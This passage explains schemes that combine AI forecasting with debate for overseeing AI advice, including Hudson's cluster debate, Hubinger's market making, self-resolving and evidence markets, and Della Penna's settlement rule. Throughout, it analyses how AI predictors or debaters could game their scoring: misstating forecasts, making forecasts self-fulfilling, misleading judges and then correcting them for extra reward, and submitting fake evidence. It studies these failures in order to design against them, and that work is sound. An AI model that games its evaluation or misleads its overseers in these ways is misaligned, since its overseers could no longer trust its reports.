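Hudson's theorem assumes a principal who can compare whole probability distributions. Hudson concedes that people start to have trouble at around ten possible outcomes, and a useful forecast would contain orders of magnitude more. Hudson suggests a debate about how to summarise the forecast. One debater groups outcomes that have something in common into clusters and gives each cluster's total probability. The other debater can split the clusters, and they take turns. Hudson hopes that in equilibrium the first debater would offer the fewest clusters for which no further split changes the principal's mind.

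In the earlier example of the council choosing between flood barriers, barrier A usually saves more money but has a 5 percent chance of a disastrous failure, while barrier B has no such risk. The full forecast for A lists thousands of combinations of finishing dates, costs and floods.

| Step | Clusters for barrier A | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|
| First debater's summary | On time 80%; late 20% | A |
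| Second debater splits "late" | On time 80%; late but holds 15%; late and fails 5% | B |
| Someone splits "fails" | As above, with failure by day 2% and by night 3% | B |

If the first debater had expected this reply, it would have started with "holds 95 percent, fails 5 percent". Given that summary, the council chooses B immediately, and no further split changes its choice.

Hudson's sketch doesn't specify the payoffs. In a simple version, the second debater wins if a split changes the council's choice, and the first wins otherwise. The first debater could also transfer a small amount of reward to the second for each cluster, which would discourage long lists and keep the payoff zero-sum. The predictors would still compete on accuracy, and the observed outcome would determine their score.

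The forecast is the ground truth for the debate. Software can add up the probabilities in a cluster, so a debater can't invent a figure and can mislead only by choosing what to show. The honest side therefore has much less to counter than in an ordinary debate, where it must be ready for any lie. This setup resembles the debates about science-fiction stories, in which software checked the quotations.

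Checking is harder if the predictor is a language model that can't list every outcome. Software would have to draw sample outcomes and count how many fall in each cluster. With 1,000 samples, it would usually estimate a 5 percent risk at between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, but it would miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster 37 percent of the time. Someone must also decide which outcomes count as a failure, and the debaters may disagree about that.

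Splitting clusters creates a new weakness, because a split can change the council's mind for a bad reason. If the council treats every listed danger as at least 1 percent likely, a debater could split a 0.5 percent risk of collapse into five causes of 0.1 percent each, and the council would count it as 5 percent. It would help to let the other debater merge clusters again, or to require the same clusters for both barriers.

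Hudson recommends using separate models for the predictors and the debaters. If the same model did both jobs, it could make its case easier to win by misstating forecasts for rejected actions, which it is free to do. Separate models don't help if the forecasts leave something out. For example, if the predictors forecast only what bridge inspectors will record, no grouping of their forecasts will reveal the cracks that the inspectors miss. There appears to be no published experiment on debating clusters.

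### Forecasting the judge's final belief

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different combination in *AI safety via market making*. One model forecasts what a human judge will believe at the end of a discussion, and another supplies the arguments. For a yes-or-no question, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The forecaster states the probability that it expects the judge to give to "yes" at the end.
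2. The arguer writes whatever argument will move that forecast furthest, in either direction.
3. The forecaster updates its forecast, and the arguer tries to move it again.
4. After a number of turns, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Developers reward the forecaster for matching the judge's final belief and reward the arguer for changing the forecast. After training, they discard the arguer and use the forecaster to answer questions.

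The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. Suppose shares that pay one euro if the answer is "yes" cost 60 cents, and shares in "no" cost 40. A trader with an argument that will raise the probability to 80 percent can buy "yes" shares before presenting it and expect to make 33 cents per euro spent. If the argument will instead lower the probability to 30 percent, the trader can buy "no" shares and expect to make 75 cents per euro. Traders could profit from any argument that would move the price, so if it stays at 60 cents, presumably no such argument exists. A stable forecast would therefore show what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant, whereas an ordinary debate might test only the two most convincing positions.

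The payoff in market making isn't zero-sum, because the arguer can move the forecast without making the forecaster less accurate. Market making also scores the forecast against the judge's final belief. If a false argument convinces the judge more than any correction does, a perfect forecaster will predict the false belief. Hubinger accepts that debate shares this weakness, and hopes that cross-examination would expose many lies.

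#### When the forecast changes the belief

In the simplest version, the judge doesn't see the forecast, but the forecast still affects what the judge reads, because the arguer looks for whatever will move it most. If the forecast gives "yes" a 90 percent chance, the arguer has more reason to argue for "no".

The influence becomes direct if the arguer can quote the forecaster. Hubinger allowed this in response to an objection about long calculations. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, debaters can settle the total of a long list by disputing one half at a time. But in market making, the judge can't trust the arguer's total for either half and would have to read the whole list. Hubinger therefore let the arguer cite the forecaster's answers for the two halves, so that the judge only has to add them.

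But a judge who trusts the forecaster's answers can accept a false claim through circular reasoning. For example, the forecaster might justify 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8, and then justify 2 + 5 = 8 with 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger's solution works if every question leads to simpler ones that the judge can eventually check, which is much easier to arrange for arithmetic than for questions about policy.

A judge who sees the forecasts can also make them come true. Suppose the judge ends up 30 percent confident after seeing any forecast below 50 percent, and 95 percent confident after seeing any higher one. Forecasts of 30 and 95 percent would both be accurate. If developers use the log score to measure how well the forecast matches the judge's final confidence, the forecaster's expected score is −0.61 for forecasting 30 percent and −0.20 for forecasting 95 percent, so it gains by making the judge more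 certain.

Using two forecasters with a zero-sum score would cancel this gain but, as with the bank run, wouldn't determine which of the two beliefs the judge ended up with. Hubinger would instead train the forecaster to ignore the effects of its own forecast, but developers would need a way to check that it did.

#### An arguer paid for surprise

Training is also unlikely to produce stable forecasts. Once the forecaster anticipates every argument, the arguer earns nothing, so the arguer has a reason to become unpredictable. For example, in a game with 100 coins, 70 of them showing heads, the models can see every coin, but the judge sees only those the arguer reveals and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If the arguer has ten turns and reveals one random coin each time, the judge will on average see 7 heads and guess 7 + 45 = 52. The best forecast of the judge's belief is therefore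 52, although the truth is 70. Each coin still moves the forecast a little, so the arguer keeps earning.

An arguer that plans ahead might mislead the judge early on, then collect a second reward for correcting the mistake. Hubinger therefore wants an arguer that considers only its current turn. He sees this as an advantage because it may be easier to check that a model does no long-term planning than that its planning stops at the end of a debate.

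Some questions would take people far longer to settle than any training discussion could last. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries, so a forecast of the person's opinion after ten more arguments might reflect little more than their starting assumptions.

Hubinger's proposal included no experiments, though he thought they would be valuable. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models, which buy and sell claims at prices set by an automated market maker. The final price is meant to reflect what the models collectively believe rather than a person's considered opinion.

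### Settling predictions that never resolve

If the outcome of a forecast will never be observed, the principal could hold a debate and have predictors forecast the verdict instead. Suppose judges get 80 percent of debates right and make their mistakes at random. A predictor that gives a claim a 90 percent chance of being true should give it a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent chance of winning the debate. The principal can recover the original 90 percent by subtracting 0.2 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.6.

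Suppose the predictor can anticipate that judges will always fall for a particular fallacy. It might give a claim a 100 percent chance of being true but only a 10 percent chance of winning the debate. The same correction would turn that 10 percent into −17 percent, which is not a valid probability. Once predictors can foresee the judge's mistakes, rewarding accuracy means rewarding them for predicting what persuades the judge. If they can also take part in the debate, they can increase their reward by causing those mistakes.

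#### Using the last forecast as the answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a prediction market that needs no judge. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organiser treats the final forecast as the answer and pays the earlier forecasters according to how much closer they moved the market to that answer. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

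The flat fee matters because a forecaster can mislead the next one. Suppose the market stands at 50 percent, the first forecaster's evidence supports 60 percent, and the next forecaster, who reports last, has equally weak evidence. Under the log score, an honest report from the first forecaster earns about 0.02 on average. If the first forecaster instead claims 90 percent and the last one believes it, the final forecast will average about 90 percent, so the lie earns 0.36.

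If many forecasters with independent evidence report after the lie, they will eventually outweigh it. When the final forecast is almost always right, a forecaster who claims 90 percent loses about 0.29 on average, while one who reports honestly still earns 0.02. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium if the payments stop early enough. They assume that the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the true answer.

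Copies of one model made strongly correlated errors in the market and debate experiment. Using such copies would violate the independence assumption, so adding more of them might never outweigh a misleading report. Shared misconceptions would also go uncorrected, because the last forecaster would have them too.

There is little evidence from real markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a prediction market that correctly predicted 75 percent of the results when scientists repeated earlier studies. The repetitions took longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. However, the traders had expected the actual results to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy doesn't show that self-resolving markets work.

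#### Paying for evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays people for evidence as well as forecasts. Its main example is a market on which language model is better at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and each question counts in favour of the models that get it right.

Good evidence lowers a multiplier on the traders' log scores. Since log scores are negative, lowering the multiplier earns money for the trader who submits the evidence. A trader who leaves the forecast at 50 percent but lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 gains 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 whichever model wins. At a forecast of 90 percent, the same evidence would earn about 0.07 on average, so the reward is largest when the forecast is most uncertain.

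The evidence can also settle the bets. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, it draws the winner by a lottery that favours the model with more support. This gives traders less reason to hide evidence against their bets. If the market closes at 100 items and one trader holds 10 of them, the organiser can make the lottery random enough that hiding all 10 changes either of two models' chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. But if one model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly and the other 40 percent, the better model would win that lottery only 57 percent of the time. A less random lottery would pick it 95 percent of the time, but the limit on the trader's possible gain from hiding evidence would rise to 50 points.

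Hossain and colleagues point out that the organiser can ignore the lottery's result and study the evidence instead. This works only if the evidence is genuine, and their theorem covers traders who hide evidence but not traders who make it up. In the sharper lottery, 10 fake items out of 100 could raise a model's chance from 50 to 73 percent. The trader who submitted them would profit from both the payment for evidence and any bets on that model.

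A language model checks each item to keep out fakes. Traders who disagree with its decision can stake money and write a counter-argument, and the same model then decides again. This is a short debate, and it too depends on a judge who can recognise the better argument. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

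#### Keeping advisers away from the answer key

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) states a general rule for such schemes: an adviser's report may influence the decision, but not the evaluation that determines the adviser's own pay. Della Penna calls this separation "settlement factorization". For example, a company choosing a software supplier can read every supplier's proposal, but it should pay the winner based on hidden tests, not on a reviewer's impression of the winner's report.

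Even a small influence on the evaluation can reward dishonesty. Suppose the true chance of success is 50 percent, but an adviser who reports 60 percent also raises the chance of a favourable evaluation to 60 percent. The adviser's expected penalty under the Brier score is then 0.24, compared with 0.25 for an honest report. An adviser can also benefit from a bias it didn't cause. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, but the evaluator says "yes" 60 percent of the time. An adviser who scores 1 point for agreeing with the evaluator then averages 0.6 for saying "yes" and 0.4 for saying "no".

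Della Penna proves that honest advice is safe if m > D + 2Lε. Here m is the smallest amount an adviser loses by misreporting under an uncontaminated evaluation, D is the most the adviser can gain from influencing the decision, L is the range of possible payments, and ε is how far the actual evaluation can depart from the uncontaminated one. With m = 0.10, D = 0.02, L = 1 and ε = 0.10, the condition fails, because the right-hand side is 0.22. Raising all the payments tenfold doesn't help, because the profit from exploiting the evaluator also rises tenfold. The principal could instead use the uncontaminated evaluation in a random sample of cases, but with these figures the sample would have to include more than 60 percent of the cases.

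Debate deliberately breaks Della Penna's rule, since each debater addresses the judge who decides its reward. It relies on the opponent's reply as a safeguard. A principal who uses debates to settle forecasts should therefore at least bar the predictors from debating and choose debaters with no stake in the forecasts.

Della Penna also shows why paying advisers according to their joint verdict works badly in large groups. In his example, each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and the majority decides. With 51 advisers, one report almost never changes the verdict, so lying lowers an adviser's expected payment by at most about 0.001 when payments range from 0 to 1. If the principal instead pays each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others, the expected payment for honesty is about 0.40 higher than for lying. This scheme still rewards agreement rather than truth, so it fails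 if the advisers share a misconception. Della Penna suggests several experiments but reports none.

### Forecasts for the facts, debate for the choice

A simpler combination has predictors forecast the consequences of each option and debaters argue about which consequences to prefer. Suppose the predictors expect a bypass to save drivers eight minutes a day but force forty families out of their homes, and a bus lane to save three minutes without displacing anyone. Observing the outcome can't settle whether the extra five minutes are worth forty homes, but debaters can raise considerations that the city has overlooked. The predictors compete to forecast the consequences of the city's chosen option most accurately, and the debater who argued for that option wins the debate.

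Zero-sum scoring is particularly useful here because equally informed predictors have the same expected score whichever side wins the debate. A predictor with better information about bypasses than its rival would have a higher expected score if the bypass were built, and if the same model also served as a debater, it could argue for building it. This is another reason to use separate models for prediction and debate.

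The debaters can still damage the predictors' incentives by attacking the forecasts. In the running example, an optimistic principal takes action 1 despite X's false warning about it, so X loses points. But if a debater persuades the principal to believe the warning, the principal takes action 2 and X loses nothing. The debaters should therefore argue about how good the consequences would be and leave the probabilities to the predictors.

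Hudson's theorem also requires consistent preferences. If debates led the city to prefer the bypass to the bus lane, the bus lane to a tunnel and the tunnel to the bypass, no option would be best and the theorem's guarantee would not apply. No published experiment appears to have tested this way of combining debate with predictors trained on a zero-sum score.

#### A recommender and a forecaster

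In Oesterheld's alternative, one model recommends an action and is rewarded for results, while another forecasts the consequences and is rewarded for accuracy. This also separates choosing from forecasting, but without a debate. In the running example, a recommender that gets a reward of 1 for success has an expected reward of 0.5 from action 1 and 0.25 from action 2, so it recommends action 1. The forecaster would score better on action 2, but it makes its forecast after the action has been chosen.

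The two models don't need the same information, but the order in which they answer matters. If the forecaster gave its forecast first and the recommender relied on it, the forecaster could steer the choice to action 2, as a single predictor would.

Hudson's answer is that a person should choose after seeing the forecasts. This helps if the rating leaves out something important. For example, if the city's rating counts only minutes saved, the recommender may choose a route through a nature reserve. A city comparing forecasts could see the predicted damage and reject the route.

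Letting the principal refuse creates a new problem for Oesterheld's scheme. If the forecaster scores zero when the city drops a project, it does better by making a forecast bleak enough that the city drops the project than by making an honest forecast that scores −0.693. Adding a large enough bonus to every scored forecast would instead reward it for making projects look attractive. The city could solve this by using two forecasters with a zero-sum score and relying on the more favourable forecast. The two forecasters would need the same knowledge as each other, but the recommender could still know things that they didn't.

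Hudson's answer therefore matters most when the principal wants to be able to reject the recommendation. If the principal will follow the recommendation anyway and can rate the result reliably, Oesterheld's scheme is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. Debaters could help with the rating by pointing out harms the principal had missed, but the recommender's reward would then depend partly on which debater argued better.

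| Combination | Who earns what | What settles the score | What it relies on | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over clusters | Predictors earn for relative accuracy, debaters for a summary that survives or a split that changes the choice | The outcome for predictors; the principal's choice for debaters, with the forecast as a check | Equally informed predictors | Splits can exaggerate small risks |
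| Market making | The forecaster earns for matching the judge's belief, the arguer for moving the forecast | The judge's final belief | A judge whom good arguments can correct | The forecast can change the belief |
| Self-resolving market | Forecasters earn for moving closer to the last forecast | The last forecast | Many forecasters with independent evidence | Early reports can mislead later ones |
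| Evidence market | Traders earn for forecasts and evidence | A lottery weighted by the accepted evidence | A judge who rejects fakes | Fake evidence can pay twice |
| Forecasts with debate over the choice | Predictors earn for relative accuracy, debaters for winning the choice | The outcome for predictors, the principal's choice for debaters | Equally informed predictors and a consistent principal | Debaters can discredit a true forecast |
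| Recommender and forecaster | The recommender earns for good results, the forecaster for accuracy | The outcome and the principal's rating of it | A reliable rating | A right to refuse rewards misleading forecasts |
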